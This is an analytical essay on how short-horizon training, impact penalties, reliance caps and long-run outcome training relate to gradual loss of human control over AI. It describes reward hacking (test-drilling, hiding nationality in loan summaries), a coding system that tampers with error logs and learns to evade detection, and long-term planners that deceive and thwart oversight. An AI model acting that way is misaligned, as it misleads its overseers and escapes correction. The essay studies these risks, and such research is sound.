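Before MONA existed, two AI safety researchers had argued about whether myopic training was worth the trouble. In 2020, Richard Ngo pointed out that every way of approving actions one at a time has an equivalent in ordinary reinforcement learning. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Ordinary training with discount factor γ and the reward

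r = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

has the same optimal policy as myopic training on M. The subtraction cancels the credit that ordinary training would otherwise give an action for what comes after it. So if the approval is good enough to produce safe behavior, some ordinary reward would do so too.

Myopic training also makes the supervisor's job harder. If an AI system sends an email, an ordinary supervisor can wait for the reply before rewarding the system, but a myopic supervisor has to decide at once whether sending it was a good idea. Ngo concluded that people would be doing difficult forecasting for little gain in safety.

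Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that myopic training needn't produce a system that thinks only about the short term. But Shah argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to, because a person would have to approve each step. Shah's example was a program in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Nobody judging the boat's individual moves would have approved of the circling. Ngo replied that a supervisor watching closely enough to disapprove could just as well lower the reward.

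They agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. If people can't, their approval is only as good as their predictions, and waiting for the real outcome would be more accurate. Shah thought people could, partly because the overseer might be more capable than the system, for example with help from other AI systems.

The later experiments give each of them some support. With identical rewards, ordinary training produced cheating and MONA didn't, as Shah would expect. But Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary, and the summary's approval depended on how that decision scored. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, even though its own training was still myopic, because basing approval on outcomes brings back the problems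 of rewarding outcomes.

Filan uses Ngo's argument to distinguish three kinds of overseer. One who doesn't foresee that a trick will work won't approve it, and one who understands the trick will reject it. The dangerous overseer correctly predicts a good result but doesn't notice the bad way it comes about. A prediction market could be an overseer of this kind, since some traders might recognize the trick and bet on its success without telling anyone why.

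Shah's point about small errors is much weaker for slow side effects, because it is about one disastrous plan, while drift consists of many choices that are each nearly right. Suppose approval is never wrong by more than 0.05. The action with the highest approval can then be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, which is not catastrophic. But if the errors are all in the same direction, 10,000 such choices can add up to a loss of 1,000.

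### Effects the overseer doesn't foresee

Suppose a finished email gives the woman 0.1 more points of satisfaction than an email with one paragraph left for her to write. Over 200 emails a year, she gains 20 points of satisfaction but loses Spanish she would value at 60 points. The correct forecast is a loss of 0.3 points per finished email, which outweighs the 0.1 gain and makes the unfinished email better. But an overseer who looks at one email and asks whether it will harm her Spanish will reasonably answer no. If the overseer forecasts no loss, MONA trains the assistant to write finished emails, as ordinary myopic training would.

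The overseer would do better to judge what would happen if the assistant always responded this way. That requires evidence about people as well as good sense. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from slow and expensive sources, including whole research projects, as long as it doesn't depend on the actual outcomes of the system in training. An overseer could therefore use trials of earlier assistants, such as those in which programmers learned less when an AI wrote their code. But if a developer kept updating the overseer's forecasts with results from each new version, the updates would form an outer loop, and selection could again favor assistants that influence the results.

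MONA accounts for a long-run effect only if the overseer knows about it, has a rough idea of its size and cares about it. Its advantage over longer-run training signals is that nobody needs to measure the effect for each user. But it doesn't optimize effects that nobody anticipates.

### Penalties on change

Another approach is to penalize a system for changing the world more than its task requires, without listing in advance what it shouldn't change. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018, and Alexander Turner and colleagues soon followed with attainable utility preservation. Both methods ask what the system could still achieve after an action compared with what it could have achieved after doing nothing. The penalty has roughly this form:

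penalty = β × average over many goals of [value after doing nothing − value after acting]

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and "value" is how well the system could pursue a particular goal from then on. In relative reachability, each goal is to bring about one possible state of the world, and only losses count. In attainable utility preservation, the goals are other reward functions, even random ones, and gains count as well as losses. The second method therefore also discourages a system from gaining abilities it doesn't need, for example by picking up a master key on its way to water the plants.

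In a simple example, a robot earns 10 points for reaching its charger by a short route, on which it breaks a vase, or 8 points by a detour that leaves the vase intact. There are four possible states, because the robot can be at the charger or the door and the vase can be intact or broken. After the detour, the robot can still reach all four. After the short route, it can no longer reach the two with an intact vase, so it has lost half of its options (ignoring travel time). With a penalty weight of β = 10, relative reachability subtracts 5 points from the short route, leaving 5, so the robot takes the detour even though nobody specified a penalty for breaking vases.

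The first tests used small grid worlds much like this one. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent had to create or remove certain patterns without wrecking others. A penalty based on a single random goal let it complete its tasks and avoid many side effects with modest overhead. This is encouraging because the penalty didn't describe which patterns were worth protecting. However, damage to a pattern in SafeLife appears immediately and in one place, so the test doesn't show whether the method would prevent side effects that are delayed or spread out.

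Such penalties would mostly miss slow effects on people, because they measure what the system can still achieve. If the woman forgets her Spanish, the assistant can still get a perfect email to Seville, so the penalty doesn't count her forgetting as a loss. Designers could measure what she can achieve instead, but they would need a model of her abilities and how they change.

Even then, the effect of each action would be too small to matter. Suppose finishing an email for her lowers her ability to write alone by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raises the assistant's rating by 0.1. The penalty changes the assistant's behavior only if β is above 1,000. At that strength, any reply that changes her options by 0.01 is penalized by more than 10 points, over 100 times the gain from the better rating. The assistant would avoid telling her anything important, such as that her landlord is about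 to sell the apartment.

Effects spread across many people are even harder to detect. If a million programmers each post slightly fewer explanations because an assistant answers their questions, no single conversation noticeably changes what anyone can do. The loss is noticeable only when the effects of all the conversations are added together, and a penalty calculated for one conversation leaves out the others.

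Oberman identifies another gap in any check on single messages. A message can recommend what the person was already going to do and still make them rely more on the adviser. Because the message doesn't change what the person does next, a check that measures that change would not flag it, however strict the threshold.

### Limits on the relationship

For the model in which reliance on advice grows with use, Oberman's own proposals limit how much an adviser can influence a person, whatever the adviser says. Checking at launch that reliance is low doesn't help, because the adviser's later messages can raise it. The limit has to come from outside the conversation and stay in force.

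A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level, written ε̄, for the whole relationship. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, Oberman proves that the adviser can reduce the value the person is still able to secure alone by at most

ε̄ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.95, a person's total discounted value is at most 20. A 1% cap limits the loss to 4, a fifth of the maximum. A 5% cap allows a loss of 20, so the bound guarantees nothing, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

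The cap doesn't undo damage that has already happened. In Oberman's example of a permanent bad state, an adviser with 1% influence eventually pushes the person into it. The expected loss, measured from the start, is about 16% of the total value, which is within the bound because later rounds count for less. By round 300, however, the person has almost certainly lost everything that depended on the good state. Oberman leaves open which rule, if any, could limit this kind of damage.

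A cap doesn't necessarily remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance either, since building it up to the cap may still be worthwhile. A periodic reset, which returns the user's reliance to zero after each session, removes the incentive in Oberman's example if sessions last no more than 15 rounds. But if messages built reliance ten times as fast, building it would be worthwhile in sessions of only three rounds. To set the session length, a designer therefore has to know how persuasive the system is, and a more capable system might need much shorter sessions.

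A reset also doesn't limit how reliant a user becomes within a session. With the stronger messages, reliance could reach 77% by the end of 15 rounds. Wiping the assistant's memory also doesn't remove the user's habit of trusting it. Oberman accounts for this with a starting level of reliance that can be high for a trusting user. The closest experimental evidence, a trial by Akbulut and colleagues, isn't encouraging because repeated exposure mattered more than whether the chatbot knew anything about the user.

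Neither limit restores a lost skill. If the woman's Spanish has declined, setting her reliance to zero means that she writes her own emails but writes them poorly. A limit on use, as distinct from Oberman's cap on influence, could prevent some of the decline by leaving her some practice. In Caosun and Aral's model, someone who never does more than a fifth of their work with AI keeps at least 80% of their potential. But she would also lose most of the help. Oberman's limits have a similar drawback, because a cap restricts good advice along with bad and a reset deletes information that makes an assistant useful.

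### Training on later results

The most direct remedy for a short training horizon is to lengthen it. Denton and colleagues propose that developers train and evaluate chatbots on how people fare over months and years, in addition to immediate ratings, which they don't want to replace with one fixed idea of a good life. Developers would have to work out where immediate and long-term benefits conflict, and state whose welfare they are optimizing and over what period. The paper is a research agenda and reports no test of the proposal.

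Early recommender systems optimized clicks, views and likes. When researchers and platforms noticed that these measures often diverged from people's longer-term interests, many platforms moved to measures such as retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. But retention mostly measures value to the platform, and addiction can raise it because people who can't stop scrolling also keep coming back. Denton and colleagues report that optimizing retention often fails to reduce long-run harms such as addiction and weaker human relationships, or even makes them worse. Some platforms have tried measures based on asking users about their well-being, but how to optimize for well-being remains an open problem.

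Measuring long-run effects is slow and expensive. Diary studies and surveys that follow the same people for years are hard to run at the scale training needs. Their results tend to arrive after developers have finished the model and rarely influence the next one. *Position* adds that credit assignment gets harder as the horizon grows, and that companies that charge by usage profit from more conversation even when less would be better for the user.

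*Position* proposes a more modest start, in which each provider offers at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Providers could measure how much users regret a decision and whether they make progress toward their own goals. Users would also choose a role for the assistant, such as a concierge that does what they ask or a coach that challenges them, and could always overrule it. Letting users choose avoids much of the paternalism of deciding what is good for them, but it would also limit the benefit, since people who sign up for a coach are probably not those most at risk of becoming dependent.

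### How a longer horizon can backfire

The main objection to training on later results is that it can give the system a control incentive over whatever affects them, such as the woman's Spanish. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that designing a system with a longer planning horizon brings more of the world within its reach. They cite a recommender whose designers extended its horizon to include content creators' satisfaction, which made it sensitive to what keeps creators and viewers on the platform or drives them away. They don't think short horizons are always better. A self-driving car that looks only a moment ahead might slam on the brakes at every stop sign, while one that plans too far ahead might crawl along to save fuel and enrage other drivers.

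Whether a longer horizon helps depends on what the later signal measures. Here are four invented ways in which the assistant could respond to the woman's requests, with all results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Response | Rating today | Still subscribes in a year | Score on a Spanish test in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished email | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Finished email, with remarks that put her off trying alone | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
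| Email with one paragraph left for her | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Finished email, plus drills on the exact test questions | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Training on today's rating selects the finished email, and the woman's Spanish declines as a side effect. If training adds the subscription to the rating, it selects the discouraging remarks, which score 1.65, over the plain finished email, which scores 1.50. Her Spanish ends up worse than under myopic training, and the decline is no longer a side effect. If training adds the test score instead, it would select the email with a gap if only the first three responses were available. But a system that discovers the drills gets 1.75 for them, and the woman can then pass a test without being able to write to her landlord.

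Designers can make this kind of cheating harder by changing the questions, having an independent body run the test, or not telling the system what the test contains. They could also keep the test out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a model. This reduces the pressure to cheat but doesn't eliminate it, because a company that keeps choosing the model with the best results is still optimizing against the test in an outer loop. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria to multiply.

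One compromise between waiting for results and guessing at them is to show raters a simulated outcome of an AI system's reply before they judge it. A 2025 method by Liang and colleagues, which Farquhar and colleagues describe, does this to reduce flattery, and it avoids the year-long wait. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulated hindsight riskier than a forecast for very capable future systems, because a reply can then earn approval by leading to an outcome that only looks good. That risk may well be smaller than the harm from raters who never consider long-term effects when the system is a chatbot that helps with emails, but it could be larger for a system that can plan how to make people dependent.

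### Late effects and unmeasured effects

The methods differ in how far they deal with effects that come too late and with effects that nobody measures:

| Method | Effect comes too late | Nobody measures the effect |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Helps if the overseer foresees it | Helps if the overseer thinks of it |
| Penalties on change | Help if the loss of options is visible right after the action | Help if the change is large and affects what the penalty tracks |
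| Cap on influence | Doesn't bring it into training, but limits one kind of harm | Same |
| Periodic reset | Doesn't bring it into training, but can remove an incentive to build reliance | Same |
| Later ratings or retention | Help | Don't help, and may reward the harm |
| Later tests of skill or well-being | Help | Help with whatever the tests measure |

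## Arguments over how much this adds to gradual loss of control

How much these methods matter for human control depends on how large their long-run side effects are compared with other causes of lost control. Few researchers have made that comparison directly, so most of the relevant arguments come from a wider debate about how people might lose control to AI systems.

### The case that side effects are central

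Side effects appear late, are hard to trace, and can add up over billions of interactions. They may also weaken the skills and institutions people would need to correct them.

This weakening matters most, because it can decide whether a harm levels off. Let H be the accumulated harm on a scale from 0 to 1. New harm arrives at a constant rate of a per year, and people remove existing harm at a rate of c per year. H then settles at a/c. Now suppose that harm also weakens the people who remove it, so that their capacity shrinks to 1 − H:

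change in H per year = a − c(1 − H)H

Since (1 − H)H is never more than 1/4, people can never remove more than c/4 per year. If new harm arrives faster than that, H keeps rising until nobody can correct anything. With c = 0.4, the limit is 0.1:

| New harm per year | Final level if correctors keep their capacity | Final level if harm weakens them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
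| 0.11 | 0.28 | 1 |

Delay makes this worse. The middle row has a tipping point at 0.66. The harm settles at 0.34 if people start correcting it at once, but if they notice nothing for eight years, it reaches 0.72 and they can no longer bring it down.

These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the harm weakens everyone who could correct it. In practice, some teachers, regulators and researchers would keep their skills, and AI might make them better at finding problems. Trials have shown that people can learn less when an assistant gives them the answers, but nobody has shown that this makes a society worse at correcting AI systems.

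*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing can fail when the available indicators lag behind events. Long-run side effects could damage all three steps, because people would notice the effects late, understand them less well as their own skills declined, and not know which system to change.

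The loss might also stay hidden until a crisis. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish a quick, decisive loss of control from an accumulative one, in which weaknesses build up until something triggers a collapse. They point out that every AI system involved may be working exactly as it was trained to. A hospital whose doctors are out of practice, for instance, might run well until its software fails.

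### What Christiano blames on short-run measurement

The best-known argument for a slow catastrophe is the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It starts by observing that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. To win someone's vote, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But a friend can't use trial and error to help that voter work out which candidate would bring about the society the voter wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded.

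Christiano gives other pairs of this kind, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources. In each pair, the first goal is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap by searching through a huge number of strategies for achieving that goal. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) summarizes the result as lopsided progress, in which optimization continues well after the measurements stop tracking what people want.

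Christiano blames short-run measurement for the direction in which society moves, but most of the damage in his essay comes from optimization rather than from unoptimized effects. Companies end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators, and police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints. Because suppressing complaints improves its score, a police system that does this has a control incentive over them. An unoptimized effect would be something like detectives forgetting how to investigate a burglary because software does it for them.

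Longer measurement wouldn't solve Christiano's problem either. People can fix bad measures for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them. They then leave the repairs to trial and error too, which optimizes for some other easily measured goal, possibly over a longer period. In this account, how long people wait matters less than whether they can measure what they care about.

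The essay does support the idea that people's ability to correct problems could decline. Christiano expects human reasoning to lose ground to manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error, and expects millions of systems with simple goals to work against any large attempt to fix the problem. People may never agree that something has gone wrong, partly because many of them will be getting richer. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added that people couldn't easily reverse the change once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no alternative workforce and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them.

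Two parts of Christiano's scenario are doubtful. First, some of the behavior in it, such as extortion that doesn't lead to an arrest months later, takes planning that a system would have trouble learning from quick measurements alone. Second, the scenario requires millions of systems with different simple goals to push in a common direction, just as the argument about side effects requires drift, but the systems might mostly cancel each other out.

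### Effects that don't resist correction

The case that side effects are minor starts from the difference between an unoptimized effect and a control incentive. If a system gains from suppressing complaints and people block one way of doing it, the system has a reason to find another. But if training never rewarded an assistant for weakening its users' skills, a developer who learns of this effect can change the assistant, and the assistant has no reason to undo the change.

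This holds only if the change doesn't lower the reward. Suppose the developer makes the assistant leave one paragraph of each email for the user to write, and ratings fall. The next round of training on ratings will push the assistant back toward writing whole emails, even though nothing in that training rewards weakening users' writing skills.

People may also defend a side effect they profit from. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign against regulation as a case of economic power shaping both government policy and public attitudes. A company whose customers have become dependent on its assistant might campaign in the same way.

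In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue more broadly that systems with short-term goals are relatively safe. They define short-term systems as those whose products, such as a program or a bridge design, people can evaluate on their own merits. A long-term system carries out a strategy over years, and nobody can confidently judge the strategy until it has played out. They argue that short-term systems, by design, can't have any long-term goals, including taking over the world.

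They add that people facing a long-term AI system will have short-term systems to help them. They imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They don't expect the second company to have a decisive advantage, because the real world is chaotic. Past a certain horizon, even a brilliant forecaster can't do better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence helps less with strategy than with engineering.

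As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about AI, because the differences among these men are small compared with the possible difference between a person and a future AI system, and because pay depends on much besides ability.

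Barak and Edelman's argument is about AI systems that deliberately take control, and they acknowledge that short-term systems may bring many other risks. A system without long-term goals can still have long-term effects. Their reassurance also depends on people staying good at their own part of the work, since the human chief executive has to judge what the AI engineers deliver. If side effects erode that judgment, the first company slowly loses its advantage, even though no AI system planned it.

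As a safeguard, they propose that an AI adviser explain how each decision would improve something people can understand, such as revenue or market share. This would protect a company from strategies that nobody can follow, but it would also steer the company toward whatever is easy to measure, which is what worries Christiano.

### How corrections can lengthen a horizon

One reply to Barak and Edelman is that short-term systems may not stay short-term. Suppose a company judges a coding system by error logs and user reports from the first hour after each release. Training favors code that works, but also code that keeps errors out of the logs. A month later, the company discovers the tampering and trains the system against it. The system can satisfy the company by no longer tampering with the logs, or by tampering only in ways that nobody discovers within a month. If it learns to do the latter,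 the correction has stretched its horizon from an hour to a month. Further well-meant corrections could stretch it more, together acting as an outer training loop.

The company could avoid this by having experts judge the code without running it. But running a program is a very good way to find out whether it works, so a rival that trains on real results would probably sell better software. Carlsmith's work, discussed below, raises the same concern about competition.

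The strength of this pressure depends on who the tampering harms. A company that uses a dishonest coding system, like one that employs a dishonest accountant, suffers much of the harm itself, which gives it a reason to look for a proper solution. If the harm falls mainly on outsiders, the cheap repair is more tempting.

If the reply is right, the danger would come from systems that acquire longer-term goals while their developers believe they are training them on short tasks. That wouldn't make unoptimized effects more important.

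### Long-term plans without long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems that plan far ahead have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in the most capable ones. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

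Cohen and colleagues' proposal would not address the side effects of short-horizon systems. It could also rule out one remedy, since training a very capable assistant on how skilled its users are a year later might turn it into the kind of agent they want to ban. Someone who accepts their argument could reasonably prefer an assistant that weakens people's Spanish to one with plans for the next decade, because people can at least test for lost Spanish.

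To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to check both the discount factor and how companies retrain their systems, because retraining can make even a recommender with γ = 0 behave as if it planned ahead.

People want long-term results, though, which makes long-term planners attractive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a short-horizon system can sometimes produce such results. For example, someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how could ask an AI system for the next step, reward it at once if the step looks good, carry out the step, and ask again. The system seeks only the immediate reward, but if the user can reliably recognize good steps, its best way to earn that reward is to suggest steps that really lead to the billion.

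The method depends on steps being easier to check than to invent. Carlsmith gives several reasons it may fail. The steps may be too hard for people to check, or developers may be unable to ensure that a system cares only about the short term. Somebody could also convert a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term one fairly easily, and the method may not compete with training directly on long-term results. Carlsmith thinks people may well train systems with long-term goals anyway.

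Even when checking fails, a short-horizon system seems less dangerous than a long-term planner. Carlsmith notes that if it can fool you, you get plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans that help an AI system take over. But side effects can arise even when the plans work. You could approve every step of a plan to make a billion dollars, make the money, and find that nobody in your company understands how the company operates.

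Carlsmith also observes that developers already use short training episodes to prevent some delayed harms. For example, they train chatbots to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that wouldn't go off for ten years. This works because people know what bombs do. They know much less about how a person would be affected by having an AI finish their emails for ten years.

### When institutions no longer need people

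In Kulveit and colleagues' account, gradual loss of control requires neither long-term planners nor slow side effects. They point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. People buy things mainly with money they earn by working. If AI systems do the work, most people lose that income unless governments redistribute it, and companies have less reason to produce what people want.

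States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can give its citizens less attention. In culture, ideas that ruined the people who held them have tended to disappear with those people, which has naturally limited harmful ideas. AI systems could create and spread ideas without that limit.

The assistant that weakens the woman's Spanish by writing her emails to her landlord in Seville may also take work from a translator there. Her lost practice is an unoptimized effect, while the translator loses work because the assistant is cheap and does the job well. Training the assistant on how well its emails turn out over a year would probably make it a better substitute for the translator.

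Two questions help to sort the steps in the argument. Would a step still happen if developers trained AI systems on long horizons? And would it still happen if one company or government took every late effect of its own choices into account, including effects on others, while its rivals carried on as before? Kulveit and colleagues don't sort the steps this way, so the answers below are judgments about their scenario:

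| Step | With long training horizons | If one decision-maker counts all late effects | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies replace workers | Still happens | Still happens, at rival companies | Competitive adoption |
| Managers hand decisions to faster AI systems | Still happens | Still happens, at rival companies | Competitive adoption |
| People and companies stop investing in skills that AI may soon have | Still happens | Slows down | Uncounted cost |
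| People turn to AI companions for endless affection | Happens less, if novelty explains some of the appeal | Happens less with that company's product | Partly short horizon |
| Media exploit psychological weaknesses | Still happens, and may get worse | Still happens, on rival platforms | Competitive adoption |
| Quirks of one AI model spread to later ones | Still happens | Slows down | Uncounted cost |
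| Laws become too complex for people to understand | Still happens | Mostly stops in that country | Uncounted cost |
| States automate their armies and offices | Still happens | Still happens, in rival states | Competitive adoption |

Short horizons are a main cause only for AI companions, and even there they are only part of the cause, because the extra appeal of warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial shrank over a month but didn't disappear.

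The spread of quirks from one model to another comes closest to a purely unoptimized effect. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally manipulative persona called Sydney. Users' posted conversations and newspaper coverage then entered the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, easily falls into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. Nobody had trained Bing Chat to influence its successors, and a longer training horizon would hardly have prevented this, since no ordinary reward would include effects on another company's model. The harm was small, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent the behavior.

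Several rows could fit under another heading. A ruler might automate the police because machines don't refuse orders, and counting late effects won't deter a ruler who wants them. Most of the competitive steps would also slow if every company and government counted late effects at the same time, but that would require an agreement that countries could enforce. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

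Side effects could still speed up these steps. A company has less reason to keep junior staff who never learned the work, and voters who rarely form their own opinions may be slower to object. But in this scenario, people would lose influence even if workers kept all their skills, as long as machines were cheaper and better.

### Doubts about the gradual scenario

Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions treat people well largely because they need them. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Britain ended its slave trade in 1807 at considerable cost, although enslaved people had no vote and little economic leverage over Parliament. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the state has continued to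 depend on them.

Another doubt is whether people with faithful AI advisers would let this happen. An adviser could warn a voter that a new law weakens elections, or help thousands of workers bargain together. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they don't think making individual systems faithful is enough. An honest adviser could tell a translator that their job is about to disappear, but might be unable to save it.

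Kulveit and colleagues also expect attempts to protect people in one area to create weaknesses in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government also restricts harmful AI-made content, it gains power over what people read. The researchers believe people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

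This reasoning overstates the certainty of failure in places. People who can defend a payment in court, or whose constitution guarantees it, are less dependent than people whose payment a minister can cancel. Still, the reasoning shows why noticing the problem might not be enough.

### Ozone as a test of whether people correct slow harm

People have noticed and corrected a slow, worldwide externality before. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. They are harmless to breathe, but high in the atmosphere they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The dates of recovery below are projections from the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion 2022*, by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, and mean a return to the ozone levels of 1980:

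| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1930s | Companies begin selling CFCs |
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs destroy ozone |
| 1978 | The United States bans most spray cans that use CFCs |
| 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| 1987 | Governments agree on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production |
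| 1996 | Rich countries' deadline for ending nearly all production |
| 2010 | Developing countries' deadline |
| About 2040 | Expected recovery over most of the world |
| About 2066 | Expected recovery over Antarctica |

The treaty is one of the great successes of environmental policy, and it came only two years after the report of the hole. But companies had by then been selling the gases for more than half a century, and full recovery will take almost 80 years from the treaty. Someone could cite this history as evidence that people will correct the side effects of AI, or as evidence that they will do so late.

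Several things helped. Molina and Rowland worked out the mechanism from chemistry before anyone had seen the hole. The British team in Antarctica had measured ozone in the same way since the 1950s, so it had a baseline. Fairly few companies made the gases, and they could develop substitutes. Governments could also detect cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

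AI shares some of these advantages. A few companies make the most widely used models and can change them much faster than anyone can clean the atmosphere. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years. People can also relearn many skills.

But nobody can measure human control as well as scientists can measure the thickness of the ozone layer. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws. They acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a culture serves people.

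Substitutes are a harder problem. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it, so manufacturers could replace the gas and keep the benefit. But when someone wants an AI to write an email for them, giving them what they want also takes away their practice at writing.

Ozone depletion also did not make the people trying to stop it less capable. Chemists could still do chemistry, and governments could still negotiate, as well as before. If AI use weakens the people who would have to study and regulate it, the comparison is too optimistic.

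The comparison is also flattering because it uses a famous success. Climate change is more like AI, since fossil fuels are part of nearly everything an economy does. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half since governments agreed on the first climate treaty in 1992, even though scientists identified the cause long ago and measure it precisely.

### How much time slow effects have

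Slow effects matter less if much faster changes overtake them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development considerably (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026).

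The difference is large for anything that builds up over years. Suppose a side effect starts at the end of 2026 and keeps closing the gap to its final size at a steady rate:

| Time to reach half its final size | Share reached by the end of 2027 | Share reached by the start of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 99% |
| 10 years | 7% | 59% |
| 25 years | 3% | 30% |

If very capable AI arrives in 2027, its supervisors will have learned their professions largely without AI. Their skills may have faded a little, but if they fail, it can't be because their generation never developed expertise. By 2040, today's ten-year-olds will be early in their careers, and some may have used an AI assistant for every school essay.

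Rapid progress could also speed up the side effects. If better models lead people to hand over work five times as fast, an effect that would have taken ten years to reach half its full size would take two. By the end of 2027, it would have reached 29% of its full size instead of 7%. Christiano thinks fast progress makes the problems in *What failure looks like* worse, and that with very fast progress they would occur inside an AI company instead of across the world.

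The habits of a few thousand researchers and engineers might then matter a great deal, while a billion people's writing skills would have little effect on the outcome. Such habits can change quickly. At the software company that doubled its output, the share of code changes that people reviewed fell sharply in just over two years. If employees of AI companies stop checking the work of systems that help to build the next model, that side effect could contribute to a loss of control even on a short timeline. It would be much easier to correct than a worldwide decline in skills, though, because a company can order its staff to check more of the work.

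Over the longer forecast, the competitive causes also have more time to take effect. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch (2024), who estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in human extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Critch expects this to happen mainly through the automation of whole industries, which doesn't depend on anyone losing a skill.

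A later date would also help people correct slow effects. The end of 2026 is about 13 years from the start of 2040. It took that long to get from Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer to the Montreal Protocol, and they already knew which chemicals to blame.
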